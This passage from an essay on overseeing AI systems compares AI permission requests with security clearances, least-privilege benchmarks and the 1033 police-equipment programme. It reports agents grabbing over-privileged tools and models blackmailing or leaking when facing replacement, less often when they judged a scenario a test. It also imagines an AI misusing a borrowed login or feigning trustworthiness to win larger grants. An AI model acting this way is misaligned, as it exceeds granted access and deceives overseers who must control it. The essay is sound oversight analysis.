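| GLM-5 | 8.6% | 12.9% | 3.4% | 1.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 9.7% | 14.4% | 5.2% | 2.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 17.5% | 27.3% | 21.6% | 6.1% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 21.7% | 27.3% | 19.0% | 18.2% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 31.8% | 37.4% | 29.3% | 22.2% |
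| Qwen3.5-397B | 33.3% | 42.4% | 45.7% | 13.1% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 37.1% | 49.6% | 49.1% | 17.2% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 43.4% | 51.8% | 41.4% | 24.2% |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 55.9% | 72.7% | 74.1% | 28.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 64.9% | 83.5% | 87.1% | 37.4% |

Six of the eleven models in the table exceed 30%. Newer models have replaced most of them, but the results vary enough between models that an overseer should find out which one a system runs on.

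The temporary failures account for much of the problem. GPT-5.2 chose a higher-privilege tool first in only 5 scenarios, after trying one lower-privilege tool in 13, and after trying two in 35. Yang and colleagues suggest that repeated failures reduce an agent's confidence in the lower-privilege tools, even though the errors have nothing to do with permissions.

*FORTIS* (2026) similarly tested whether ten models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, would pick the least powerful sufficient skill from a list when given no instruction about privilege. The models often chose a more powerful skill than the task needed, and did so more often when the request was incomplete or stressed convenience, according to the summary in Tu and Tu's *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026). A hurried message from a ward could easily leave out details and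 stress convenience.

### Instructions and training

Training a model to refuse harmful requests doesn't reliably stop it from using more privileges than it needs for legitimate tasks. Yang and colleagues applied an existing method of this kind to two small models. Both models' scores for harmful behaviour fell steeply, in one case from 67.4% to 10.5%. But that model's rate of over-privileged choices fell only from 68.8% to 62.5%, and the other's rose from 50.4% to 60.7%.

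Telling the agent about least privilege works somewhat better. The researchers instructed it to prefer the least privileged tool, avoid higher permissions unless necessary, and retry at the same level first. The agent then made over-privileged choices less often, but the instruction had less effect after tools failed.

Their own remedy was further training in two stages. First, the models learned from 1,994 worked examples that compared the tools' permissions and distinguished temporary failures from real limitations. Then they practised on new tasks, with a reward of 1 for finishing with lower-privilege tools alone, 0.3 for using a higher-privilege tool only after trying all the lower ones, and −1 for using one sooner. Smaller adjustments to the reward discouraged long answers. The rate for Qwen3-8B fell from 64.9% to 27.02%. After the same training, the rate was 39.71% for Qwen3-4B and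 18.93% for a version of it that reasons before acting. All three kept at least 95% of their earlier scores on tests of knowledge, mathematics and tool selection.

Such training may not carry over to unfamiliar settings. Tu and Tu trained a small model on 1,500 tasks of their own, with penalties for using more authority than a task needed. On new tasks in the same environment, the best of three training runs raised the rate of success without excess authority from 64.36% to 98.48%. On ToolPrivBench, however, the over-privilege rate fell only from 45.2% to 45.0%. Training on another 400 tasks, half of them modelled on ToolPrivBench, lowered it to 38.05%, and adding an instruction about privilege lowered it to 26.65%. A supplier's statement that its model has learned least privilege is therefore weak evidence for the hospital unless somebody has tested the model on hospital work.

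ToolPrivBench measures how agents choose among tools they already have. The agents can't ask a person for more access in the simulation, so the benchmark doesn't show what they would request. An agent that uses an administrator's tool when one is available might be more careful if it had to ask, or it might ask for the tool at the first error message. An overseer who receives a request soon after a failure should find out whether missing permission caused the failure. If the hospital AI asks for write access on a day when the pharmacy's messaging system is down, the director should have the messaging system repaired.

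### Working out which permissions a task needs

An AI's own request is an unreliable guide to what it needs, so engineers have built programs that work out the necessary permissions independently. *MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) places such a program between an agent and services like Gmail and Slack. The agent submits its plan as a list of calls, which are single operations such as reading a message. The program finds the smallest set of permissions that covers all the calls and asks the user to approve any that the agent lacks.

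To do so, it first reconstructs a hierarchy from each service's public documentation, in which a permission that allows everything another allows, and more, ranks above it. Then it solves an optimisation problem:

minimise Σ cost(v) · x(v), such that the chosen permissions cover every call in the plan

Here x(v) is 1 if the program chooses permission v and 0 if it doesn't, and cost(v) is the number of different calls that v allows.

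Suppose the hospital AI plans to read an order and change its time, and three permissions are available. "Viewer" allows four calls, one of which is reading an order. "Scheduler" allows six, including both calls in the plan, and full write access allows thirty. Choosing the narrowest permission for each call separately gives viewer plus scheduler, whose call counts add up to 10. MiniScope would choose scheduler alone, with a count of 6. Such overlaps are common. In Google Calendar, 24 of the 37 calls can be made under more than one permission.

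Zhu and colleagues also applied the program to the connectors through which ChatGPT and Claude reach other services, and found six that requested more permissions than their functions required. ChatGPT's Gmail connector, for example, requested permissions for 50 calls when 32 were enough. These included permissions to change and delete emails, although the connector offered only to read them.

MiniScope finds the smallest set of permissions that the agent's plan needs, but it doesn't check whether the task requires that plan. If an instruction planted in an email adds a deletion to the plan, MiniScope will include permission to delete. The user still has to judge whether the deletion belongs in the task, and can refuse the request if it looks odd.

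### Errors in both directions

Asking a language model to infer the permissions is simpler, but the results are often wrong. Zhu and colleagues gave five models a plan and a list of which permissions allow which calls. The commercial models found the smallest set in 70–83% of cases, and the open ones in 20–34%. In most of their errors, the commercial models chose permissions that were too broad. When plans involved several applications, the models' choices allowed an average of 1.12 to 2.19 times as many calls as necessary. Some sets were too narrow to carry out the plan, especially for Outlook, where permission names suggest a hierarchy that doesn't exist.

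Noyan (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, measured how often a model grants unnecessary permissions or withholds necessary ones when it sees only a description of the task. The test used 100 office tasks and 15 possible permissions. Claude Haiku 4.5 granted at least one unnecessary permission in 42% of tasks and withheld a necessary one in 11%. For RoBERTa-large, a much smaller model that Noyan trained for this purpose, the rates were 23% and 21%. Before the experiment, Noyan set a standard for practical use that included withholding a necessary permission in fewer than 10% of tasks, and no setting of either model met the standard.

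Yan, Weng and colleagues (2026), in *Do Coding Agents Understand Least-Privilege Authorization?*, asked models to write file permissions for 120 programming tasks. Leading models often left out access that a task required while granting access that it never used. More reasoning only made each model more consistent in its own kind of error. The models did better when they first walked through the task and listed everything it might need, then questioned each entry. This raised success on sensitive tasks by up to 15.8% for models that had been too strict, and made attacks less successful for all the models. A hospital committee could do the same by having a pharmacist draw up the list and someone else try to shorten it.

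In principle, granting too few permissions is safer than granting too many. Noyan's earlier paper, *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* (2026), explains that an unnecessary permission gives an attacker more to work with, while a missing one only makes the task go worse, though it adds that missing permissions disrupt work in practice. At a hospital, such a disruption can delay a patient's dose. Surapani and colleagues accordingly want evaluations of least-privilege systems to count wrongful denials and the burden on users, as well as the attacks prevented.

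Unnecessary grants and missing permissions also call for different remedies. In Noyan's test, three of the fifteen permissions, all for reading stored information, made up 58% of the RoBERTa model's unnecessary grants, so a person could check those three by hand. The missing permissions were spread almost evenly over twelve permissions. Nobody can list them in advance, so an AI with a narrow grant needs a quick way to ask again.

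An AI system will probably have to ask for permissions again when its work changes. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* describes an agent that needs two read-only tools to summarise a software project's open issues. The user's next task, repairing a failed build, requires permission to change the code. An overseer could avoid the second request by granting everything at the start, but the agent would then be able to change code while it only needed to read issues.

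An overseer can also test whether a permission is necessary by taking it away. *Aletheia* (2026) runs a coding agent on a task with every permission requested in a set of instructions, then repeats the task with the same instructions but one permission removed. The agent may find another way to finish. If two permissions are substitutes, removing either one alone does no harm, so both look unnecessary even though the agent needs one of them. The overseer should therefore also test the reduced set as a whole. *Permission Denied* (2026) measures how an agent's success and costs change as restrictions tighten, which is useful when a narrower grant works but takes longer.

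### Request (a): drafting medication orders

The director of the invented hospital can now answer request (a), for write access to medication orders. The figures that follow are also invented.

The task is to get each medicine to the ward by the time the patient needs it. In the pharmacist's sample, faulty orders held up 130 of the 200 late deliveries. To prevent such delays, somebody must notice the fault and somebody must correct it. The AI can already notice faults because it can read the orders. It asked for write access because it planned to correct them as well.

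The director considers three narrower options. The AI could alert a pharmacist, which requires no new access to the orders, but the pharmacist would have to open each order and type in the change. The director could let it change only the time. That would have prevented 120 of the 130 delays, but a wrong time would take effect at once and could mislead the nurses. Or the AI could draft the corrected order for a pharmacist to confirm.

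Drafting covers all 130 cases, including the 10 that needed more than a new time, but no order changes until a pharmacist agrees. It lets the AI propose more than the time-only permission does, but change less on its own.

The director tests full write access and drafting on a copy of the order system, using last month's orders. The median delay falls from three hours to 1 hour 45 minutes with full access and to 1 hour 55 minutes with drafting, so drafting meets the director's two-hour target. If the director hadn't set that target in advance, the AI could always argue that the last ten minutes made full access necessary.

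The counter-offer to the AI is this:

- **Operations:** it may draft a change to an existing order and withdraw its own drafts. It may not create orders, cancel them or confirm anything.
- **Objects:** it may draft changes only to orders whose delivery is due within four hours.
- **Amount:** it may submit up to 60 drafts a day. The trial produced about 40, which would take a pharmacist some 40 minutes to check.
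- **Time:** the grant is a lease that ends after one month unless the director renews it.

The order system itself has to enforce the confirmation. If the AI could also use an account that confirms drafts, it could confirm its own and would in effect have full write access. The arrangement also depends on pharmacists reading the drafts, which gets harder as the number of drafts rises. At night, when no pharmacist is on duty, drafts would wait until morning. The AI might rightly point this out, but the smallest remedy is to send urgent drafts to the pharmacist on call.

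### Request (b): computing has no natural minimum

Request (b), for ten times the present computing allowance, is harder to cut down. The AI either can or can't complete the task without a given permission, but with a tenth less computing it will still assign the beds, perhaps slightly worse. Almost any amount does the job to some extent, so "the smallest amount that works" has no definite meaning until the director decides how good the result must be and works out how much each further unit of computing improves it.

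The director can estimate this by repeating the trial on the borrowed machine with several different allowances. Suppose the results are as follows.

| Computing allowance (present = 1) | Average wait for a bed | Minutes saved per added unit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 180 minutes | – |
| 2 | 165 minutes | 15 |
| 4 | 157 minutes | 4 |
| 10 | 154 minutes | 0.5 |

The full request would shorten the average wait by 26 minutes. Four times the present allowance would shorten it by 23 minutes, which is 88% of the benefit for a third of the extra computing. If the director wants each added unit to save at least three minutes, the counter-offer is four times the present allowance. The right threshold depends on what a unit costs and what else the hospital could do with it.

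Returns don't always diminish so smoothly. The scheduling program might need 8 units to finish its search before the morning round. Allowances of 2 and 4 would then show almost no gain, and the director would wrongly conclude that more computing is useless. The trial should therefore include the full amount the AI asked for. A rerun also can't show how staff would have acted on a better schedule, so the real saving could be smaller or larger than the one in the table.

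A smaller grant may be enough here too. If the AI runs short only between seven and ten in the morning, when most discharges happen, the hospital could lend it the extra units for those three hours. A more efficient scheduling program might make the extra units unnecessary.

Limiting the purpose of a grant matters more for computing than for most permissions, because spare computing can run almost any program, while permission to draft medication orders has few other uses. So the director should assign the extra units to the bed-assignment program and block the AI from using them for anything else.

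## Vetting the requester: lessons from security clearances

Least privilege limits what a requester can do with a grant, whatever the requester's character. The director of the invented hospital may still want to know whether this AI system is fit to have even narrow permission to draft medication orders. Governments have long asked the same question about people who seek access to secrets. In the United States, officials decide who may have access under published criteria, in a formal process called adjudication. The government publishes many of the contested decisions with the names removed.

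### Eligibility, doubt and need-to-know

Federal agencies take their criteria from the *National Security Adjudicative Guidelines* (2017), usually called SEAD 4, issued by the Director of National Intelligence as Security Executive Agent. Its thirteen guidelines cover allegiance to the United States, foreign influence, foreign preference, sexual behaviour, personal conduct, finances, alcohol, drugs, psychological conditions, criminal conduct, the handling of protected information, outside activities and the use of information technology. Each one explains a concern and lists facts that raise or mitigate it. For example, unpaid debts raise a concern, but they count for less if a lost job or a medical emergency caused them and the person acted responsibly.

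Adjudicators weigh all the reliable information they have about an applicant, good and bad, rather than adding up points. SEAD 4 calls this the whole-person concept. They consider nine factors, including how serious, recent and frequent the conduct was, what motivated it, and how likely it is to happen again. They can deny a clearance over one grave problem or several small ones taken together. Refusing to give investigators full and truthful answers will normally result in a denial.

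A good motive for past conduct therefore counts, but only as one of nine factors. None of the thirteen guidelines gives an applicant credit for the good they would do with the access. Agencies consider the benefit of granting access mainly when deciding on a waiver, which lets them clear someone despite a substantial problem if the benefit clearly outweighs the concern. An agency can also attach conditions, such as extra monitoring, when an applicant has only partly resolved a problem. But no agency may clear a current unlawful drug user for any reason, even through a waiver.

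Anything still uncertain at the end counts against the applicant, because "any doubt shall be resolved in favor of the national security".

A clearance doesn't entitle its holder to see everything at that level. The holder must also need the particular information for their work, a separate test called need-to-know. Under SEAD 4, looking at material beyond that need is a reason for concern. If the hospital applied both tests, it would refuse full write access to an AI with a perfect record when drafting orders was enough for its work. It would also refuse drafting access to an AI that needed it but had falsified its logs.

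### Who carries the burden

Thomas Egan was a labourer at a naval base in Washington State that serviced Trident nuclear submarines. In 1983 the Navy denied him a clearance, citing convictions for assault and for possessing a gun as a felon, two earlier gun convictions that he had not disclosed, and past drinking problems. Egan replied that he had paid his debt to society and sent favourable statements from his supervisors. The Navy did not change its decision, and Egan lost his job because it required a clearance.

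In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the Supreme Court held by five votes to three that the board hearing federal employees' appeals could not review the Navy's reasons for denying a security clearance. The justices reasoned that nobody has a right to a clearance, and that a decision about one is a prediction of future behaviour, not a judgment of character. Access must be "clearly consistent with the interests of the national security", so decisions "should err, if they must, on the side of denials".

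The outcome in doubtful cases depends on the burden of proof. Suppose a reviewer thinks an applicant is 60% likely to be safe. The government would refuse the clearance under the standard in *Egan*, but would have to grant it if it needed to show that a denial was more likely right than wrong.

Justice White, dissenting, objected that an agency could now dismiss someone as a security risk without any hearing on whether the allegations were true. *Judicial Interpretations of Egan* (Fisher, 2009) points out that the case began as a narrow question about what Congress had intended in a statute, though officials often cite it for sweeping presidential powers. The case is good authority for putting the burden on the requester, but weaker authority for excusing the overseer from giving reasons. In the Defense Department's hearings for contractors' staff, the two sides share the burden. The government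 must prove any disputed facts, and the applicant must then show why those facts shouldn't prevent a clearance.

An AI system has no livelihood to lose, so White's objection is weaker at the hospital. But the rule on doubt is harder to justify there, because some patients may keep waiting for their medicines if the director turns down a doubtful request. An agency that turns down a doubtful applicant can usually hire someone else, and the applicant is the main loser.

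### One appeal, step by step

The Defense Office of Hearings and Appeals (DOHA) hears the contractors' cases. In the DOHA Appeal Board's *ISCR Case No. 99-0228* (2001), the applicant had taken more computer access than he had been given, for helpful reasons. The decision predates SEAD 4 but applies earlier versions of the guidelines on information technology and personal conduct.

The case began in September 1999, when the government sent the applicant its statement of reasons. He had worked with a defence agency for 12 years. He had installed a Trojan horse, a disguised program that in this case captured passwords, on one of the agency's computers and copied it to three other workstations. He had also exploited a security weakness to get a higher level of access than he was authorised to have.

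At the hearing in May 2000, he said he had installed the program to demonstrate a vulnerability and had used the higher access to help a system engineer who asked for assistance. The judge cleared him that August, finding that nobody had briefed him on the agency's computer rules, that he had sought no personal gain and meant no damage, and that three years had passed without further trouble.

The government appealed. An appeal of this kind is not a second hearing, since, as the DOHA Appeal Board's *ISCR Case No. 24-01547* (2025) repeats, the Board only considers claims that the judge made a harmful error. Here it found several, and in March 2001 it reversed the decision. Its answers to the judge's main points were these:

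- Nobody had contradicted the applicant's account of why he did it. The judge still had to ask whether it was plausible and fitted the other evidence.
- The missing briefing was no excuse. A person with his training knows not to capture other people's passwords, and the record showed he was aware that some of his actions were unauthorised.
- His motives were relevant but did not settle the matter, because someone who recklessly breaks basic security rules is a threat even without a sinister purpose.
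- The engineer's request for help gave him no authority, since nothing showed that the engineer could waive the rules.
- The three clean years did not help him, because he still believed he had done nothing wrong.

Suppose the invented hospital AI had used a pharmacist's login to correct a late order after a ward manager asked it to sort the problem out. A sympathetic director could easily reason, like the first judge, that the AI meant well, nobody had told it not to, and nothing has gone wrong since. The Board's answers apply almost word for word, including the one about the engineer, because a ward manager's request for help can't authorize access to medication orders that the manager has no power to grant.

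SEAD 4 makes some allowance for good intentions. One mitigating condition covers minor misuse of computers done solely for efficiency. An AI that reran a harmless report without permission might qualify, but one that collected passwords would not.

Excellent service doesn't make up for ignoring a limit either. The applicant in the DOHA Appeal Board's *ISCR Case No. 14-05127* (2016) was a retired head of a military agency, and the judge called his character evidence the most impressive he had seen. While in uniform he had promoted a new technology, and after retiring he became chief executive of the company developing it. Government lawyers told him five times that the law barred him from representing the company to officials on that programme. When the contract ran into trouble, he still lobbied senior officials for money and more time, and suggested that another service take over the programme.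 The judge denied the clearance and the Board agreed. An AI that is refused and then takes the same request to one manager after another shows the same fault, however good its work is.

### How well vetting works

Nobody can directly measure how well clearances keep out spies, because agencies learn about the spies they cleared and later caught, but seldom about those they turned away or never noticed. The best data are on one tool, the polygraph, which records heart rate and other bodily responses while a person answers questions.

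The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) describes a hypothetical test of 10,000 employees, 10 of them spies. The test is more accurate than the research on polygraphs supports. An examiner can set it to catch most spies or to spare most loyal employees. The last column of the table is calculated from the report's figures.

| Setting | Spies who fail | Loyal employees who fail | Spies who pass | Chance that someone who fails is a spy |
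|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catch most spies | 8 | 1,598 | 2 | 0.5% |
| Spare most loyal employees | 2 | 39 | 8 | 4.9% |

With the first setting, the agency has to investigate about 200 loyal people for each spy it finds. With the second, eight of the ten spies pass and go back to work, so passing lowers the chance that an employee is a spy only from 0.1% to 0.08%. The cause is the low base rate, the share of spies among everyone tested. Loyal employees outnumber spies by 999 to 1, so even a small rate of false alarms flags more loyal people than there are spies.

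The committee concluded that if agencies use polygraphs at all, they should treat a failed test only as a reason to investigate further. Doctors can screen for rare diseases with imperfect tests because they can usually follow up a positive result with a better, more expensive test, but no such follow-up exists for the polygraph. The committee also warned that officials who trust the polygraph too much may relax their other precautions.

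The Defense Personnel and Security Research Center (PERSEREC) keeps a database of Americans who committed espionage, built from public sources. The Pentagon founded the center in 1986 after the arrest of John Walker, a radioman who had betrayed the Navy's secrets for 20 years. The database covered 117 people in *Americans Who Spied Against Their Country Since World War II* (Wood and Wiskoff, 1992) and 209 in *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015* (Herbig, 2017). Of the 67 who began spying after 1990, three quarters passed on information before anyone stopped them. About 60% volunteered, most often by contacting a foreign embassy. Foreign intelligence services, family or friends recruited the rest.

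When these people decided to spy matters a great deal for vetting, because if most had planned it before they applied, a better initial investigation might have caught them. Herbig's figures on volunteers and recruits show how the spying began but not when they made the decision. According to NOIR4USA, an organisation that promotes his ideas, the psychiatrist David Charney, who worked with and researched insider spies, concluded that most had been trustworthy when their agencies cleared them and later made very poor choices in particular circumstances. He thought they shared an intolerable sense of personal failure. This is one clinician's judgment about spies who were caught, so it is weaker evidence than a count would be. If he is roughly right, an investigation at hiring could not have found an intention to spy in most of them, because they had not yet formed one.

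For decades, agencies reinvestigated cleared employees only every five or ten years, so a change could go unnoticed for years. The government has since moved to continuous vetting, in which automated checks of criminal, financial and other records run for as long as the person holds access. Its *Trusted Workforce Policy Index* lists a separate directive on continuous evaluation, SEAD 6, and a February 2020 measure on how agencies should prepare for the wider reform, Trusted Workforce 2.0. Such checks can detect an arrest or a sudden debt soon after it happens, but not a feeling such as a sense of failure.

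### What carries over to an AI system

Security staff call someone who misuses legitimate access an insider threat, and AI researchers have borrowed the term. *Agentic Misalignment: How LLMs could be insider threats*, a 2025 study by Lynch and colleagues, tested 16 models with access to email in simulated companies. The models sometimes used blackmail or leaked documents when they faced replacement or when their assigned goal conflicted with the company's new direction. The researchers compared this to a trusted employee who suddenly turns against the employer, and recommended human approval for any action with irreversible consequences. Their 2026 training-run simulations extend the idea to insiders who think they are doing right.

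Several of the thirteen guidelines have a rough counterpart for a machine.

| Guideline | What an adjudicator examines | Counterpart in the hospital AI |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign influence | Ties through which an outsider could apply pressure | Outside text that the AI reads and might obey |
| Personal conduct | Candour during vetting, and broken commitments | Whether its account of its actions matches the logs |
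| Handling protected information | Viewing or storing material without a need for it | Patient records it opened that its task did not require |
| Use of information technology | Unauthorised entry, or using one system to get into another | Attempts to use a login that nobody issued to it |

Most of the other things a clearance investigation relies on have no equivalent for an AI. It has no drinking history, no debts and no old neighbours to interview. DeBardeleben's point about professional standing implies that the threat of prosecution would not deter it.

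An overseer can run tests on an AI that no agency could run on an employee. Herbig discusses personal crises as possible triggers for espionage, but an agency can't bankrupt an analyst to see whether he will sell secrets. The director can tell a copy of the hospital AI that a newer system will replace it on Monday, leave a pharmacist's login in a file it will read, and watch what it does. The director can repeat the test a thousand times with small changes.

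Repeatable tests also ease the base-rate problem. Suppose, as in the earlier invented figures, that 100 of every 10,000 requests are harmful, and that a test performs as well as the polygraph in the first row of the committee's example, flagging 80% of harmful requests and 16% of harmless ones. It flags 80 harmful requests and 1,584 harmless ones, so only 4.8% of the flagged requests are harmful. A polygraph would provide no further useful evidence, but the hospital can replay a flagged request on a copy of the order system without harming anyone's career. Among the requests that pass, 0.24% are harmful, down from 1%, a much larger drop than the AI's kind words achieved.

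That figure holds only if the AI behaves in the test as it would on the ward. The National Research Council worried about countermeasures, tricks that let a liar pass, and an AI that recognises a test has a very good one. In the 2025 study, the researchers asked Claude Opus 4, an Anthropic model since superseded, to consider whether its situation was real. It resorted to blackmail in 55% of the runs in which it concluded that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those in which it concluded that it was being tested. The stated belief may not have caused the difference, but Apollo Research's findings on current systems point the same way. The hospital can make its tests harder to recognise by building them from the records of ordinary days. It can also compare the AI's behaviour in tests with its logged behaviour at work, and treat a large gap as a warning in itself.

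The logs have to come from a source other than the AI. The DOHA Appeal Board's *ISCR Case No. 22-02555* (2026) concerns a cybersecurity specialist who controlled the discs used to move data in a secret facility. He was required to log every disc from arrival to destruction. When security staff took over the job in 2021, they found no log for the more than eleven months he had held it. He blamed failed hard drives and testified that he had rebuilt the log and handed it over. On the third day of the hearing, he admitted that he had not. A general and several senior officials vouched for him, and he had gone five years without another incident, but the judge denied the clearance and the Board affirmed the decision in July 2026.

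Before any of this came out, a security officer had objected that the same man also ran security for the facility's computer systems. She explained that an insider-threat programme depends on keeping the disc custodian's job separate from the privileges that come with that role. The hospital should apply her rule to the AI, because it can't use a record of what the AI did with medication orders if the AI wrote the only one.

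Unlike employees, copies of an AI model share the same faults. Suppose there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that a model has some dangerous flaw, and 10,000 copies of it are at work. The expected number of dangerous copies is 10, the same as the number of spies in the committee's example, but the actual number is either zero, which is far more likely, or 10,000. Testing one copy thoroughly is therefore an efficient way to learn about the rest, but the hospital can't count on the good copies to outnumber the bad ones.

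The supplier can also replace the AI system overnight and keep its name. People change too, but an analyst is recognisably the same person on Monday as on Friday. An updated model, or the same model with new instructions or tools, may handle a medication order differently from the version that earned the director's trust. Adjudicators face a similar problem when an investigation has a significant gap, such as six months about which the agency knows nothing. If the agency grants access anyway, it records what SEAD 4 calls a deviation. The director could treat an update the same way by rerunning the tests, noting which version each part of the record belongs to, and relying less on the older part until the new version has a history.

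### What a clean record proves

Sooner or later an AI system, or the company that sells it, will point out that it has never caused serious harm. How much that proves depends first on how many chances it had. Let r be the true rate of serious harm per grant. The chance of seeing no harm in n comparable grants is (1 − r)ⁿ. To find the highest rate that a clean record leaves reasonably plausible, statisticians set this chance to 5% and solve for r:

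(1 − r)ⁿ = 0.05, so r = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 in 3/n comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. If the true rate of serious harm were above 3/n, a run of n grants without serious harm would happen less than 5% of the time, so 3/n is called the 95% upper bound. The bound is about 10% after 30 clean grants and 1% after 300, so 300 clean grants support the claim "below 1%" but nothing stronger. The AI would need 3,000 to support "below 0.1%".

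The same arithmetic works for repeated uses of a single grant. In the hospital's trial the AI produced about 40 drafts a day, so a one-month lease gives roughly 1,200. If none of them leads to serious harm, the upper bound on the rate of serious harm is 3 ÷ 1,200, or 0.25%. At that rate, one patient would be seriously harmed about every ten days. One month without serious harm can't rule out a rate that high, though the true rate may be much lower.

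Even this bound is too low if the hospital misses some of the harm. If staff notice only half of the serious cases, 1,200 clean drafts support only a bound of 0.5%. The formula also assumes that the drafts are independent, which they aren't quite, because they all come from the same model working with the same list of drugs. A change to that list could cause forty errors in a day after a month without one. When the model is updated, earlier drafts count for less as evidence, which sets n back towards zero.

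The director should also remember that the clean month reflects the work of both the AI and the pharmacist, who checked every draft. To learn about the AI alone, the director should count the drafts that would have caused serious harm if the pharmacist had confirmed them without looking. If there were 6 among the month's 1,200 drafts, the AI with full write access would have made a seriously harmful change about once every five days. That would be a good reason to keep the pharmacist, even though the month's record was clean.

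The reasoning above treats harm as a matter of chance, but a requester may choose when to misbehave. Joel Sobel, co-author of the model of ranges and reports described earlier, analysed this problem in *A Theory of Credibility* (1985). In his model, a listener relies on an informant who may be a friend, with the same interests, or an enemy, with opposite ones. An enemy can gain by telling the truth until more is at stake, much as an AI might accept a narrow grant to win a wider one.

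A simplified version shows how the stakes matter. Suppose the director makes three small grants worth 1 each and then a large one worth 20. An enemy loses the value of a grant by using it properly and gains the same amount by abusing it, and after one abuse nobody trusts it again. If it abuses the first grant, it gains 1. If it uses the three small grants properly and abuses the large one, it gains 20 − 3 = 17, so it waits. Its record on the small grants is therefore identical to a friend's. If the director began with a 1% chance that the AI was an enemy, that chance is still 1% when the large grant is due.

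The record becomes informative when an enemy would have been tempted to abuse a grant. If half of all enemies would have abused some grant, and this AI did not, the chance that it is an enemy falls from 1% to about 0.5%. One such grant is better evidence than any number of grants too small to tempt an enemy. The size of the next grant also matters. If the fourth grant were worth only 3, an enemy that waited would end up with nothing, so it would do better to abuse the first. The director would then find out while little was at stake.

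Current AI systems probably don't plan patiently enough to behave well with small grants just to win larger ones, and most overreach seems to have other causes. An AI that misreads orders will misread small and large ones alike, so a long record of small grants is evidence about its mistakes, provided the new work resembles the old. The record is poor evidence of how the AI would handle malicious instructions planted in a text, because it may never have encountered any. It is almost no evidence of whether the AI is waiting for a larger grant before misbehaving. A month of drafting without problems could therefore justify another month of drafting, but a request for full write access would require tests in which the AI had both the opportunity and a reason to do something seriously wrong, and didn't.

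## When equipment outlives its stated purpose

Suppose the director of the invented hospital gives the AI permission only to draft medication orders, and the AI passes every test. The permission can still cause trouble a few years later through purpose drift, which happens when people put a tool or power to uses other than its stated one. A long-running example is the United States programme that passes surplus military equipment to the police. Congress created it to fight the drug trade, but it now supplies rifles, trucks and office furniture for almost any kind of police work.

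### From drugs to all police work

The programme began with Section 1208 of a defence act that Congress passed in 1989 for the 1990 and 1991 budget years. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The “1033 Program,” Department of Defense Support to Law Enforcement* (2014), Section 1208 let the Secretary of Defense give federal and state agencies surplus equipment, including small arms and ammunition, that was suitable for counter-drug work. The power was due to end on 30 September 1992. Congress extended it to September 1997, and in 1996 passed Section 1033 of another defence act, a provision with no end date. People still call the scheme the 1033 programme.

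The 1989 law made fighting drugs the condition for a transfer. The new text covers equipment suitable for "law enforcement activities, including counter-drug and counter-terrorism activities", and the word "including" turned that condition into an example. Applications that mentioned drugs or terrorism still got preference, which gave every police department a reason to mention them, whatever it planned to do with the equipment. Congress later added border security and disaster preparedness to the list. The highest preference now goes to requests for vehicles used in disasters, such as high-water rescue vehicles, although the 1989 law didn't mention floods.

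Congress made each change openly and within the rules, by an ordinary vote, and each had a respectable reason.

Presidents then changed the rules several times. In 2014, after a police officer in Ferguson, Missouri, shot dead an unarmed 18-year-old, the local police met protesters with military-grade weapons and armoured vehicles. President Obama ordered a review, then issued an executive order. *LESO Public Information*, published by the Defense Logistics Agency, the Pentagon agency that runs the programme, describes that order and its successors.

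| Date | Executive order | Effect on the programme |
|---|---|---|
| January 2015 | 13688 | Barred tracked armoured vehicles, grenade launchers, bayonets and some other items, and led to a recall |
| August 2017 | 13809 | Revoked the 2015 order, so that tracked vehicles and bayonets became available again |
| May 2022 | 14074 | Restored the 2015 limits, barred silencers, and limited armoured vehicles to listed emergencies |
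| January 2025 | 14148 | Rescinded the 2022 order |
| April 2025 | 14288 | Told the Pentagon and the Justice Department to increase the supply of surplus equipment to local police |

The orders changed less than one might expect from the political argument about them. Pentagon policy already barred most of the items on the 2015 list, and police had received only three of the barred types through the programme. One was the grenade launcher. The Pentagon stopped issuing those in 1999, but nothing in the loan terms brought back the 138 that police departments still held when the 2015 order forced a recall.

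### The programme today

Since it began, the programme has transferred equipment that originally cost $8.4 billion, including $164 million worth in the 2025 budget year. Most of the items are mundane, with small arms making up less than 2% and tactical vehicles less than 1%. About 6,300 agencies were taking part in February 2025, according to the Defense Logistics Agency's *LESO/1033 Program FAQs*.

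A local police department sends its request to a coordinator appointed by the state's governor, and then to the federal office. Each request must include a written justification. For "controlled" items, such as rifles, night-vision equipment and armoured vehicles, the department must also certify that its city council or a similar body has approved the request, that it has published rules for their use, and that it trains its staff every year. The equipment is free, but the department pays for shipping, storage and upkeep.

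Controlled items have traditionally been loans, but that is now changing for some guns. Joy (2026), in *Removing roadblocks*, reports that in March 2026 a sheriff's office in Michigan became the first local force to receive full ownership of small arms from the programme. Police departments hold about 40,000 such weapons, and the agency plans to extend the policy beyond Michigan. The state's coordinator welcomed the change because departments no longer have to report modifying or damaging a gun. This saves paperwork, but the reports were also one of the few ways for the lender to learn what had become of its guns.

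### An invented agency applies

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, tested how closely officials examined a request. Its investigators made up a federal law enforcement agency and applied to join. GAO published the results in *DOD Excess Property* (2017).

In late 2016 the investigators emailed an application with a false name, staff size, contact person and location, and built a website for the agency. Programme officials asked them to correct some details and said the agency would then be approved. Officials also asked which statute gave the agency its authority, so the investigators sent a made-up passage of the U.S. Code. Nobody telephoned or visited. The agency was accepted in early 2017.

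The investigators then requested equipment through the online system. In less than a week, officials approved more than 100 controlled items worth about $1.2 million, including night-vision goggles, infrared illuminators, simulated rifles and simulated pipe bombs. Someone could have made a few of these lethal with commercially available parts. An investigator with false papers collected everything from three warehouses. Staff at two of them didn't check his identification, and one site handed over 51 illuminators instead of the approved 48.

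Officials asked sensible questions, but the applicant supplied every answer. They would have learned more from one phone call to the department that supposedly ran the agency than from the whole exchange of emails. The hospital director would make the same mistake by asking the AI why deliveries run late and filing its answer as the evidence.

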